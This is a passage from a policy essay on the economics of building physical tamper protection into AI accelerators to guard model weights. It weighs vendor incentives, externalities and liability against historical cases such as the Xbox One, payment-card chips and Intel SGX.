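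The true value could well be higher. Sales of a new chip grow after the first quarter, and if its successor arrives on time, the delayed chip loses a month near its peak. Nvidia also makes commitments to suppliers long before it sells a chip. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. Some of the memory and factory time it has booked for a new chip may be unusable for the old one.

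AMD and other challengers face the same percentage cost of delay as the market leader if their margins are similar. But they have more customers to win, so X could be larger relative to their sales. A challenger that wants to stand out has a better commercial reason to try physical protection than the leader does, provided it has chips to sell.

### Putting the protection in a separate system

A vendor can avoid most of the delay risk by leaving its main product unchanged and selling the protection in a separate version, as AMD does with its tamper-resistant Versal chips. If that version is late, customers who don't need the protection still get their chips on time.

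Suppose the secure version brings in $20 billion a year, a little under a fifth of what the labs would spend at current rates. It needs its own tapeout and testing, so engineering now costs $0.8 billion, and the tougher package adds $500 to each of about 370,000 chips. A month's delay costs at most $1.2 billion instead of $26.8 billion. Even if the feature wins no extra sales, a 5 percent premium covers the costs if there is no delay, and a premium of about 11 percent covers them if there is a month's delay. A lab worried about espionage might pay the higher premium.

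The investment is much harder to recover in a smaller market because the engineering cost stays the same. At $2 billion of sales and with no delay, the vendor would have to charge 41 percent more to break even. A separate system therefore needs large orders from several labs, or from one lab and a government. If each lab waits to see the finished product before it commits, the vendor may never start building it.

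Some of the work, such as memory encryption, is harder to separate because it has to be in the chip. The vendor must either design a second chip or put the circuits in the common one and enable them only in the secure version. The common design is cheaper to make but brings back part of the schedule risk.

### Security in a sold-out market

The example assumes that the feature brings in $4 billion of extra sales. A vendor that already sells every chip it can make would get no extra sales, because each chip sold to a new customer is one it can't sell to another. Without those sales, the gain in the example falls to $4.1 billion and the break-even delay falls to under five days.

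Supply was still short for most of 2026. Mujtaba's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that in April the chief executive of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, expected the shortage to last into 2027 and beyond. In August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that demand for the following year was "much greater than 70%" above the current year's, but that supply would allow growth of only 70 percent. In November, after Huang had resigned, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to roughly 75 percent. The increase suggests that Nvidia has found more supply, but it doesn't show that supply has caught up with demand.

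A shortage also weakens the case for charging a premium for security. In a note cited by Gerut, Bill Birmingham, managing director at Rex Financial, wrote that Nvidia has been raising prices by about 15 percent to cover the higher cost of memory. Customers are paying that increase without getting a new security feature. A vendor in this position can put its best engineers on making more chips, or faster ones, and be surer of the result than if they worked on security.

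The same problem affects what Bajarin considers the larger benefit of confidential computing, which is bringing in new cloud customers. A bank whose lawyers forbid it to put data in the cloud, for example, becomes a customer once the lawyers are satisfied. In Bajarin's illustrative base case, such conversions bring cloud providers about twice as much as the premium does. But if the provider has no spare machines, the new customer only replaces an old one. The provider then gains only the difference between what the two pay, and the chip vendor may gain nothing.

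The shortage's effect on the cost of delay is less clear. Customers have few other places to go, so more of them will wait, which lowers f. But output lost in a shortage is hard to make up later, since the factories will already be full. The loss is modest if TSMC can keep making the previous generation in the meantime, but close to the worst case if the production lines stand idle.

Vendors' incentive to invest in security should grow once supply catches up. Bajarin argues that the premium for scarce GPUs will shrink as providers add capacity, while a premium based on regulation and audits will last. Vendors would then have to compete on more than delivery dates. But to meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, engineers have to design the chips now, while the shortage makes security look like a poor use of their time.

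### What the owner of the weights stands to lose

The inequality leaves out the harm a theft would do. That harm affects the vendor's decision only if buyers will pay to avoid it, and the price they will pay depends on how much they themselves expect to lose.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect information. In their model, L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm does nothing more. Spending z lowers that chance to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm wants to minimise

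S(z, v)L + z

so it should keep spending until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z never exceeds 37 percent of vL, the expected loss before any spending.

Suppose that a state agency is certain to try, that it has a 20 percent chance of success, and that spending $100 million halves this chance. Let the chance of success after spending z be S = v/(1 + z/k), where v is 20 percent and k is $100 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, uses the same curve on a smaller scale. If a successful attack causes a loss of L, the best spending is √(kvL) − k, or zero if that is negative. The losses in the table are invented.

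| Whose loss counts | L | Expected loss, vL | Best spending | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip vendor's | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | Nothing | 20% |
| The lab's | $5 billion | $1 billion | $216 million | 6.3% |
| Everyone's | $50 billion | $10 billion | $900 million | 2% |

A vendor with only half a billion dollars at stake spends nothing voluntarily. The lab spends only $216 million, although a further $684 million would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by about $2.2 billion. This gap reflects an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that accounts for this cost by replacing the firm's private loss with the sum of private and external losses.

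Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, because people don't judge a possible catastrophe by its expected loss. The last row therefore applies the model beyond its intended use, and probably understates what the public would want to spend. The smooth curve may also make partial spending on chip security look more worthwhile than it is. A tamperproof package may give little protection until it is finished, so a firm that can't afford to finish it has reason to spend nothing on it.

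Another of their results is that very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that a firm does better to spend its money elsewhere. This fits state attackers uncomfortably well, because a lab that believes a top intelligence service will get in whatever the lab does may sensibly concentrate on keeping out criminals.

A proposal for securing AI from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, relies on the externality argument. Its writers, who also worked on RAND's report, say that AI companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm. They give the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in a model for use in a war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

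A theft might also cause the lab to lose its lead over competitors, and with it the return on its training runs. Nvidia would bear some of this loss. According to Gerut, it has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs and may owe up to $108.5 billion under guarantees, most of them for a campus whose computing OpenAI will lease. If a theft could ruin a lab, half a billion dollars is probably too low an estimate of Nvidia's own loss.

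The lab still has its model after someone copies it, so how much it loses depends on what the thief does next. Its loss can be smallest in the cases that worry governments most. The lab loses customers if a competitor sells a cheap copy, but it loses none if an intelligence service secretly uses the model to break into power companies, which may do far more damage to everyone else.

A lab loses as much to a thief who physically probes a chip as to one who breaks in over a network, so it has reason to want protection against both. But most labs will spend first on defences against software flaws and bribed employees, because those attacks seem more likely and the defences can already be bought. Until a lab has dealt with those threats, it will spend little on physical protection.

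Even a strong incentive to protect something may not be enough to keep it secure. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost the United States more than $50 billion. China still stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working inwards. A lab that rents chips from several companies likewise depends on its suppliers' security.

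### Competing labs and very large buyers

IFP's other argument is that a lab that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind if its rivals spend the same money on better models. As evidence, IFP notes that at the time Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

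Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, made a similar case in February 2024. He thought companies' incentives might get them to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Even half of that would put a company at a huge disadvantage in a race with its competitors.

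The argument that paying for security puts a company behind its competitors is weaker for chips than for most security spending. If Nvidia builds a protection into every accelerator, all its customers share the engineering cost, so none of them falls behind by paying for it. But protection can still slow training. Existing protection makes training steps at least 11 percent longer on a server with eight GPUs, and a lab that can switch it off will be tempted to do so before an important run. The labs would have to agree to leave it on, or vendors would have to almost eliminate the slowdown.

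Very large buyers could solve part of this by jointly asking for the feature. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, or 56 percent, according to secwatch.observer. Because so few companies spend so much, any vendor should find it hard to ignore a specification they share. Large buyers have done this before with Caliptra, and buying it put none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

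But a large customer has less power over a vendor when other buyers are waiting. A hyperscaler that threatens to buy elsewhere would be giving up chips that its competitors want. These customers also seem to prioritize fast deployment. Kerravala reports that they brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous system took. Egan calls performance and compatibility with existing code "crucial requirements for commercial adoption" of trusted hardware, so customers are unlikely to accept a feature that makes machines slower or harder to repair.

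Hyperscalers also have little reason to ask for protection against physical attacks, because they own the buildings and employ the guards and technicians. A specification they write will probably be good at keeping out remote intruders and at showing customers that the provider's administrators can't read their data. A chip that resists the provider's own technicians mainly benefits those customers. The labs have more reason to want one, and they account for a quarter of Nvidia's business, so they could be influential too. But they would have to ask together and accept the same slower machines.

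### Buyers who cannot see what they are paying for

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them. The security engineer Ross Anderson applied the idea to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). A vendor knows more than its customers about how secure its product is, and customers won't pay extra for a quality they can't check.

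Suppose, for example, that half of all accelerators have strong physical protection, which is worth $2,000 to a buyer and costs the vendor $1,200. The other half have weak protection, which is worth nothing, but the sales brochures are identical. Buyers who can't tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $1,000. That doesn't cover the cost of strong protection, so vendors stop offering it. Buyers then expect weak protection and pay nothing for it, even though each of them would have paid $1,500 for protection they knew was strong.

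In confidential computing, attestation proves that a chip is genuine and which software it runs, but not how hard the chip would be to open. Bajarin describes the signed attestation report as the part that matters commercially, because a compliance team can file it and an auditor can check it. A weakly protected chip can give the buyer the same paperwork as a strong one, so the vendor has little reason to spend more on protection.

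Even well-informed people can overestimate the products. In *American AI Exports Program Comments*, Jang (2025) advised the US Department of Commerce to consider protection on the accelerator when it assesses exports of AI systems, and wrote that this technology can protect weights overseas "even when local operators or state actors have physical or administrative access". Vendors do promise protection against administrators, but the claim about physical access goes well beyond what they promise, since Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks and leaves the accelerator's memory unencrypted. Buyers who believe they already have protection against physical attacks won't pay more to get it.

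Buyers also cannot see how well a vendor guards its own secrets, including the keys that sign its firmware. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. Ladish says the group got in by tricking people, without any advanced hacking tools. A customer comparing two accelerators has no obvious way to put a price on the risk of such a breach.

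The largest buyers can afford to test security that they can't see for themselves. A lab can buy a few machines and pay specialists to attack them. Jang recommends checking whether a vendor runs a bug bounty, allows outside audits and hires independent teams to attack its products. Other buyers can use published research. TEE.fail and Battering RAM showed that cheap equipment on the memory bus can defeat the protections of several processors, and any buyer who learned this could ask for something better.

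Model owners have a stronger reason to do this checking as their AI models spread to other companies' buildings, where they can't rely on their own guards. This is the source of private demand that most directly involves defending against physical attackers.

Demand from these sites may still not lead to state-grade protection. The lab can keep its best model on its own premises and deploy a smaller or older one, for which a contract and an ordinary TEE seem good enough. That choice is reasonable for the lab, but it leaves fewer customers for whom a vendor would build a tamperproof accelerator. That demand will probably grow fastest where the customer insists on the newest model and the model's owner seriously doubts the building's security.

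### Who pays when the protection fails

A vendor would have another reason to build stronger chips if it had to pay for thefts, but it usually doesn't under standard hardware sales terms. These terms commonly exclude indirect losses, which would include the value of a stolen model, and limit the vendor's liability to roughly the price of the product. AMD and Intel responded to the memory-bus attacks by calling them out of scope. They were explaining their engineering choices, but the same wording would help them against a customer who claimed the product was defective.

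If a vendor were liable for half of the lab's $5 billion loss, on top of its own $0.5 billion loss, its optimal security spending would rise from zero in the earlier calculation to about $145 million. It would also want to reduce its exposure in cheaper ways, such as buying insurance or refusing to sell to risky sites.

Large customers can negotiate better terms than the standard ones, and a vendor's reputation gives it some reason to fix failures it has no legal duty to fix. A well-publicised theft from an Nvidia TEE would embarrass Nvidia in front of the banks it is trying to persuade. These pressures work best for attacks the vendor promised to stop, which are those by remote intruders and malicious administrators. A vendor is unlikely to guarantee protection against a physical attack that its threat model excludes, and after such an attack it can point to the exclusion. A customer with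 enough bargaining power to get that guarantee could ask the vendor to build the protection instead.

Victims may also have trouble showing which product failed. A state that copies a model wants nobody to notice, and a probe on a memory bus may leave no record. If the lab learns of the theft only when a similar model appears elsewhere, it will struggle to prove whether the thief opened a server, bribed an engineer or found a flaw in the lab's own software.

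### Companies that buy chips from themselves

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own data centres, so they don't have to wait for a customer to offer a premium for security. Google is the clearest case because it designs the TPU, trains Gemini and does most of this work in buildings it owns. If someone steals Gemini's weights, Google bears the private loss, so it can count any reduction in that loss as part of the return on a more secure TPU. This adds a term to the left side of the inequality. Nvidia has that term only to the extent that it owns stakes in its customers.

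This should make Google willing to spend more than an outside vendor on protection against remote intruders and its own administrators. Yet when DeepMind listed confidential TPUs in its 2024 framework, the chip team's roadmap did not visibly change. A large company's departments have their own budgets and deadlines. The chip team has to deliver computing power on time, and DeepMind may want that power more than the protection.

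Because Google owns its data centers, it can also use guards and locked cages instead of building physical protection into the chip. These protect every generation of accelerator, and adding them doesn't affect the chip schedule. The externality remains, because Google has no more reason than an independent lab to count the harm a stolen model would do to other people.

If Google runs Gemini on TPUs at a customer's site instead of in its own buildings, someone else will control physical access to the chips Google designed and the weights it owns. Google will then have a direct financial reason to protect the TPUs against physical attacks, and it won't first have to persuade another company to pay for that protection.

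## What earlier hardware markets show

Chip companies have defended machines against the people who own or handle them, sometimes very well, but have dropped such defences when few customers would pay for them. Six earlier products allow a rough test of the incentive argument. Much seems to have depended on who lost money when an attack succeeded, and on whether that party could decide what went into the chip.

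### A console that treated its owner as the attacker

Console makers sell their machines for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games. A customer who plays copied games leaves the maker with a loss, and widespread piracy can threaten the company. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the engineering firm 3mdeb's notes on a talk by the Xbox security designer Tony Chen, gives Sega as the example. Microsoft paid to protect the Xbox One because it would have borne the losses from piracy.

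Hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, according to *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen 2019). The first Xbox sent secret start-up code unencrypted over a fast connection, and in 2002 a researcher read it with simple custom hardware. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 targeted the same kind of exposed wiring.

For the Xbox One, released in November 2013, Microsoft designed a custom chip with AMD. The engineers assumed that the owner could attach equipment to every pin, so they treated all data from outside the chip as possibly hostile, including data from the hard disk, flash storage and main memory. The processor decrypted each game and re-encrypted it with a different key before putting it in memory. A separate security processor controlled start-up. It took a fingerprint of each stage, prevented a return to older software, and made each key available only during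 the stage that needed it.

According to 3mdeb, Microsoft also wanted hacking a console to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Altering the chip's circuits would cost a pirate far more, so Microsoft accepted that someone with a semiconductor laboratory might succeed.

Microsoft could replace most of the Xbox One's software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that a hacker who broke one version could not use that to decrypt the next. Microsoft could not replace the boot ROM, the first program the security processor runs, because it is part of the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says Microsoft kept this program to about 19 kilobytes of code, protected it with two kinds of signature, and added random delays to make attacks that depend on timing harder.

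The first notable exploit, Collateral Damage, appeared in 2024. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave users control of the part of the system that runs apps but did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

The boot ROM itself remained unbroken until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which disturbs the chip's power supply at two exact moments. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called it "an impressive feat". Microsoft can't patch the flaw, and an attacker who exploits it can decrypt the console's games and firmware. The attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later One S or One X (Pure Xbox, *The Day Has Finally Arrived*, 2026).

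Twelve years is a very good record, but hackers may have tried less hard than they would have on a more popular machine. Kotaku (2026) notes that the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One two to one, and dates the PlayStation 4's jailbreak to 2016 (though Chen still counted the PlayStation 4 as uncracked in 2019). Microsoft also let people run their own software in an official developer mode, which Input's *Microsoft just secretly killed one of Xbox's best features* mentions as a possible reason for the lack of hacks. Most of the console's games also run better on a PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026). Still, the protection outlasted the business it was meant to protect, since Microsoft had replaced the console in 2020.

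AMD's work on the Xbox is relevant to AI chips. In 2013 it was already supplying a processor designed on the assumption that an attacker controlled the memory. Twelve years later, it told cloud customers that physical attacks on the memory bus were out of scope. AMD had the skills to defend against such attacks, but on the Xbox its customer, Microsoft, stood to lose money if the security failed and could write the specification.

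The work also spread beyond games. Microsoft's staff profile *Tony Chen* credits Chen with the Pluton security processor for Windows PCs. Microsoft (2020) announced Pluton with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, describing it as technology pioneered in the Xbox. Pluton protects credentials and encryption keys, which is a much smaller job than protecting a whole program in memory. Still, the example suggests that a vendor can reuse a defence cheaply once someone has paid to develop it.

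### Apple's five years of work against spyware

Apple had a less direct reason to act. Mercenary spyware companies charge their customers, mostly governments, millions of dollars for tools that break into the phones of a few chosen people. These attacks mostly harm the victims, but they also damage Apple's reputation for making safe phones. Everyone who buys an iPhone helps pay for the defence, though very few will ever be targets.

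Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defense against spyware that the company built for the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. Spyware usually exploits bugs that let a program use memory it shouldn't. Apple's chips attach a secret tag to each small block of memory, and a program must present the same tag to use that block. If the tags differ, the hardware denies access and the system can shut the program down.

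The chip designer Arm published this technique in 2019 to help programmers find bugs. Apple decided that it was too weak to stop a real attacker and worked with Arm on a stronger version, which Arm released in 2022. In one mode, the hardware reports a wrong tag only after a short delay, which an attacker could exploit. Apple insisted on immediate checks that are always on. It estimated how many checks its operating system would need and designed the processor to handle them, giving up chip area, processor speed and memory. From 2020 to 2025, an internal team attacked the design, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototypes.

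This case counts against the view that no company will devote chip area to defending against state attackers unless forced to. It also weakens the argument that release schedules are too tight for such work, since Apple releases a new phone chip every year, as Nvidia now does with its accelerators, and still completed a project that took half a decade. Apple could do this partly because it designs the processor, the operating system and the phone. According to Apple, Google had offered memory tagging on Android only as an opt-in feature, with less close support from the operating system.

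Apple's team tried to rebuild real spyware attacks against the new protection and failed. Outsiders first publicly succeeded less than eight months after the announcement. Calif's *First public kernel memory corruption* reports an attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which has the same protection. Calif, a security company, found the bugs on 25 April 2026 and had a working attack by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The attack requires an existing account on the computer, so it is much less powerful than a remote break-in to an iPhone. Apple had promised only to make attacks much more expensive, and Calif's result doesn't disprove that. But a small team needed only a week, which suggests that AI may shorten the useful life of even expensive defences.

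Memory tags also don't protect against someone who attaches a probe to the hardware. According to HWCooling's *AMD Re-Enables RAM Encryption on Ryzen CPUs Following Criticism*, Apple's computers do not encrypt all their memory. Apple has used encrypted memory for the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that has guarded fingerprints and keys since the iPhone 5s in 2013. Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's blog, says the Secure Enclave succeeded because users never had to set it up and it protected their fingerprints and money. Apple's largest recent security investment targets attacks that can reach any phone over a network.

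### Payment cards and the boxes behind them

The chip in a payment card is a tiny computer that stores a secret key and uses it to approve purchases. A criminal can copy a magnetic stripe with cheap equipment, but copying the chip requires extracting the key. Unmitigated Risk traces the idea of these smart cards to patents from 1968 and considers them the original trusted execution environments.

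When a criminal copies a payment card, banks and shops bear the loss, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard decide how to divide it. In October 2015, the networks began making shops in the United States bear the loss from a counterfeit if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe. This gave shops a reason to buy new terminals and gave banks that hadn't issued chip cards a reason to do so. Chip makers received very large orders for secure hardware, although they bore none of the fraud losses.

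Payment card chips have resisted attack well, though not perfectly. In the late 1990s, researchers showed that a card's power consumption could reveal its key, and manufacturers added countermeasures. Copying chips has remained uncommon, while more of the fraud has moved to online purchases, which don't use the chip. Card networks require independent laboratories to attack a chip design before banks can issue it. A bank doesn't have to judge the chip's security itself, so weak chips can't easily undercut strong ones the way bad used cars undercut good ones in Akerlof's market for lemons.

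Banks also use hardware security modules, the hardened boxes that RAND took as the starting point for its SL5 device. IBM built secure processors for banking in the 1980s and began selling its best-known model, the 4758, in 1998. The 4758 was a card with its own processor, memory and battery, and it could run whatever program the customer loaded. If someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures, it erased its keys. It met the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices, which gave buyers a test result they could trust.

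Buyers of the 4758 had to comply with rules as well as avoid losses. Card networks require banks to handle customers' PINs inside secure hardware, so a bank that wants to issue cards has to buy some. The market is small, but each bank needs few modules because they hold only keys and the programs that use them. If tamper protection adds $10,000 per device, a bank that needs 100 devices pays an extra $1 million. The same protection for the 370,000 accelerators in the earlier example of a separate secure system would add $3.7 billion, nearly a fifth of the $20 billion in sales.

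Sealing the hardware did not prevent attacks through its software. In 2001 two researchers at Cambridge, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without opening it, by sending it permitted commands in an order that IBM's banking software handled badly. The SL5 draft standard warns about the same kind of attack on accelerators, and a module that runs a large AI model would have far more software to check than the 4758 did.

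### Two retreats from the PC

Intel introduced SGX on desktop processors in 2015. According to Unmitigated Risk, its main purpose there was to protect copyrighted material, including films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, from the PC's owner. Film studios would bear the loss from copying, but Intel and its customers paid for the circuits. Microsoft could sell the Xbox cheaply because it expected to earn money from games, but PC buyers paid full price.

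This first version of SGX had the integrity tree that Intel later dropped on servers to allow larger memory. It was also hard to use, because developers had to split their programs into trusted and untrusted parts. Researchers began publishing attacks on it in 2017. In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors but kept it on servers, where customers would pay for it. PCs with the new processors therefore had no approved way to play Ultra HD discs.

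Unmitigated Risk concludes that copy protection alone could not sustain the technology. That seems likely, though the attacks may have contributed to Intel's decision to withdraw it. The withdrawal did not protect the machines Intel had already sold. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key for SGX from an older low-power Intel chip. Intel can't replace the key because it is built into the hardware.

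AMD withdrew a much simpler protection, Transparent Secure Memory Encryption (TSME), which encrypts all of a computer's memory with a single key. AMD says its security processor generates the key at start-up. TSME mainly protects against someone who steals a running computer and removes the memory chips to read them. The owner would bear that loss, but most PC owners will never face such a thief and wouldn't pay much for protection.

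Some of AMD's consumer Ryzen processors offered TSME, a memory encryption feature, for years. In April 2026 a Linux user, Ben Kilpatrick, found that his Ryzen 9000 no longer did. The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* reports that the motherboard maker MSI tested a consumer processor and a business model from AMD's PRO line in the same board with the same firmware, and only the PRO model encrypted its memory. The silicon was identical, but AMD's firmware had turned the feature off on the consumer chip without an announcement, and the switch in the settings menu still appeared to work.

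AMD first told the press that TSME applied only to its PRO processors, but reversed its position after critical coverage in June. Tom's Hardware's *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* quotes AMD citing "valuable community feedback" and promising to restore the option in July. Tom's Hardware's *Asus beta BIOS updates restore Ryzen 9000 memory encryption* reports that the first test versions arrived before then. ASRock (2026) lists updates that restored support on dozens of its boards during July.

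HWCooling defends AMD, arguing that the company had only advertised TSME for PRO and server processors and may never have tested it on others. Encryption also slows memory access, which matters for games. The feature is still unofficial on consumer chips, and AMD could block it on the next generation from launch.

The circuits were already in the chips AMD was selling, so chip area and design deadlines don't explain the change. It may have been an accident, but AMD's first statement suggests that it wanted to reserve the feature for customers who pay more. Charging for security can therefore give a vendor a reason to withhold it from everyone else. A secure accelerator sold only to AI labs could give its vendor the same incentive. It is also hard to notice when a protection has been removed, and in this case only an audit tool revealed it. Cloud customers can check more easily because attestation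 can report whether a setting is on.

### What separates the cases

| Product | Did the builder bear the loss? | Did it control the whole product? | Could it charge for the protection? | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through games | No |
| Apple's memory tagging | Partly, through its reputation | Yes | Indirectly, through phone prices | No |
| Payment card chips | No | No | Yes | Yes, in effect, through liability |
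| IBM 4758 | No | Yes | Yes, at a high price | Yes, for many buyers |
| SGX on consumer PCs | No | No | Hardly | Only for playing certain discs |
| TSME on consumer Ryzen | No | No | Only on PRO models | No |

In all four lasting products, a party with something to lose also had power over the hardware. Microsoft and Apple designed their own products. The card networks could tell banks and shops what to install, and banks could insist on modules that had passed a government test. The film studios had less power over Intel. They could refuse to let a PC play their discs, but Intel didn't need those discs to sell processors. No other condition was present in all four lasting products. Apple and Microsoft acted without a rule, and card chips succeeded although their makers bore no loss.

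Vendors' ability to charge for security was important, but it was not enough to produce strong protection. AMD earns extra from its PRO line, yet the line has only basic memory encryption. Customers got strong physical protection when they paid for it and had a clear idea of which attack it had to stop.

Six products are too few to prove a rule, and because they are all well known, the table probably leaves out many defences that failed without much notice. Still, the AI chip market fits the pattern closely. If an independent lab's model were stolen, the lab would lose much more than Nvidia or AMD, but it can't design their chips.

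### Bigger machines and richer attackers

The Xbox's memory encryption had to handle about 68 gigabytes a second, and a payment card exchanges only a few kilobytes with the shop's terminal. The example accelerator in the earlier estimate moves 22 terabytes a second, more than 300 times the Xbox's rate. IBM's 4758 was a type of plug-in card limited to 25 watts, which made it practical to seal. Nvidia's B300 tests allowed each GPU 1,100 watts, and a device wrapped entirely in a sensitive membrane would be far harder to cool at that power.

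The console is probably a better model for accelerators than IBM's sealed card. Microsoft left the case easy to open and encrypted what left the processor. An accelerator vendor could likewise encrypt data at the edge of its main chip before sending it to high-bandwidth memory, without waiting for memory manufacturers to change their products. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) complain in *SoK* that papers on circuit-board tampering often cite the chips that hackers add to consoles as a reason to develop new inspection methods, but rarely discuss implementation errors or the design of the whole security system.

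Attackers' budgets differ even more than data rates. The $10 million that RAND allows for an SL4 operation is about 17,000 times Microsoft's $600 target. The two figures also measure different things. A difficult, unreliable attack is almost useless to a pirate, who wants a method that is cheap to repeat on millions of consoles, but it could be enough to steal weights, since the thief may need to succeed only once.

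According to Semiconductor Engineering, the Bliss attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts after the attacker has found the right settings, and finding them can take millions of attempts. At one second per attempt, a success would take just under three hours on average, and a million attempts to find the settings would take about twelve days. Few people would do that to play a free game. An intelligence service could easily afford it, and could find the settings in advance on machines it had bought.

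Defenders of AI models may not need their protections to last as long as console makers did. Microsoft needed the Xbox to hold out for years, but a frontier model may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two as better ones appear. Three years of protection would be too short for a console but might be enough for many model weights. It would not be enough for a model that is still dangerous when it is old, since nobody can cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen payment card.

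### How close the AI chip companies come

**AMD** meets the fewest conditions, at least for accelerators. It doesn't own the frontier models that run on its chips, and its customers usually decide how to assemble and house the machines. It can charge more for security, as it does with PRO processors and the tamper-resistant Versal chips. Its history suggests that it will build strong physical protection when a large customer specifies it, but won't add much on its own. A lab that places a large order with AMD could try to specify such protection, as Microsoft did in 2013.

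Nvidia would bear some of the loss from a theft because it has invested in labs, though its stake in them is much weaker than Microsoft's in its own games. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia designs the CPUs, the GPUs and the connections among them, so it no longer has to rely on AMD's or Intel's memory encryption. That removes one excuse for a gap between the CPU's protection and the GPU's. Nvidia could charge for stronger security, but it has had little need to while its chips are sold out.

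**Amazon** designs both its Trainium chips and the Nitro system that isolates customers, and it owns the data centers that house them. Unmitigated Risk regards Nitro's enclaves as an exception in an industry that usually adapts technology made for other purposes, because Amazon designed them for the cloud from the start. This fits the pattern at Apple and Microsoft, where controlling the whole product led to a better design. Amazon also has a large investment in Anthropic, whose models run on Trainium, so it would lose something from a theft. But like the other hyperscalers, Amazon has little reason to pay for a chip that is secure against its own technicians.

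Google's position is the closest to Microsoft's with the Xbox, because Google designs the TPU and also owns Gemini, which runs on it. The main difference is that Google can rely on guards in its own buildings, while Microsoft sold every Xbox to a customer who might try to pirate games.

That difference disappears once Gemini runs on TPUs at a customer's site. The TPU 8tx is a weak test of how Google responds, because it reuses an existing chip and relies on AMD's host processor. The next generation of TPUs for customers' sites will be a better test. If Google leaves the accelerator's memory unencrypted in that generation too, it will be hard to argue that private incentives are enough for vendors with less to lose.

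## What government requirements and subsidies could change

A government can make it expensive for a vendor to leave protection out by requiring certain buyers to have it or by barring the sale of chips without it. It can also use subsidies to make protection cheaper to add. Requirements and subsidies change different terms in the vendor's inequality, aqR + mX > E + cN + dfmR/12.

Requirements mainly raise X, the extra sales that the feature wins, because X includes sales the vendor would lose without the feature. In the earlier example, Nvidia sold about $430 billion of data-centre products a year, and engineering, extra chip costs and a one-month delay cost it up to $28 billion. If no customer paid a premium, Nvidia would gain by complying only if a rule put at risk more than about 9 percent of those sales, or $38 billion. A rule that binds every vendor also lowers f, the share of a month's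 profit that a vendor loses to a delay, because customers can't turn to a rival that skipped the work. Requirements have less effect during a chip shortage, because a vendor shut out of one market can sell the same chips in another.

Subsidies lower E, the engineering cost, but they make very little difference for Nvidia's main product. If a grant paid all of the $0.5 billion in the example, the delay at which the feature stops paying for itself would rise from about eight days to eight and a half. Subsidies matter much more for a separate secure version. With sales of $2 billion, the vendor would have to charge 41 percent more to break even without a subsidy, but only about 1 percent more if someone else paid for the engineering.

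### Buying for defence and intelligence

National-security systems are the computers that handle intelligence, command forces or control weapons, and the US government buys them under stricter rules than its other computers. One of those rules has probably already influenced commercial chips. In 2022 the National Security Agency (NSA) published CNSA 2.0, a list of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, and it later set 1 January 2027 as the date from which new equipment for these systems should support them. The second version of Caliptra and AMD's Venice processors both added quantum-resistant signatures before that date. The NSA's rule was not the only cause, since cloud companies had their own reasons to prepare. But the rule was easier to follow because it named exact algorithms, vendors had the list more than four years before the deadline, and the circuits are small enough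 to include in every chip, which tamperproof packages are not.

Congress has passed a broader instruction for AI. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, took effect in December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the Pentagon acquires. The framework has to cover model weights, insider threats, tampering and counterfeit parts. Its strictest tier must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national-security systems.

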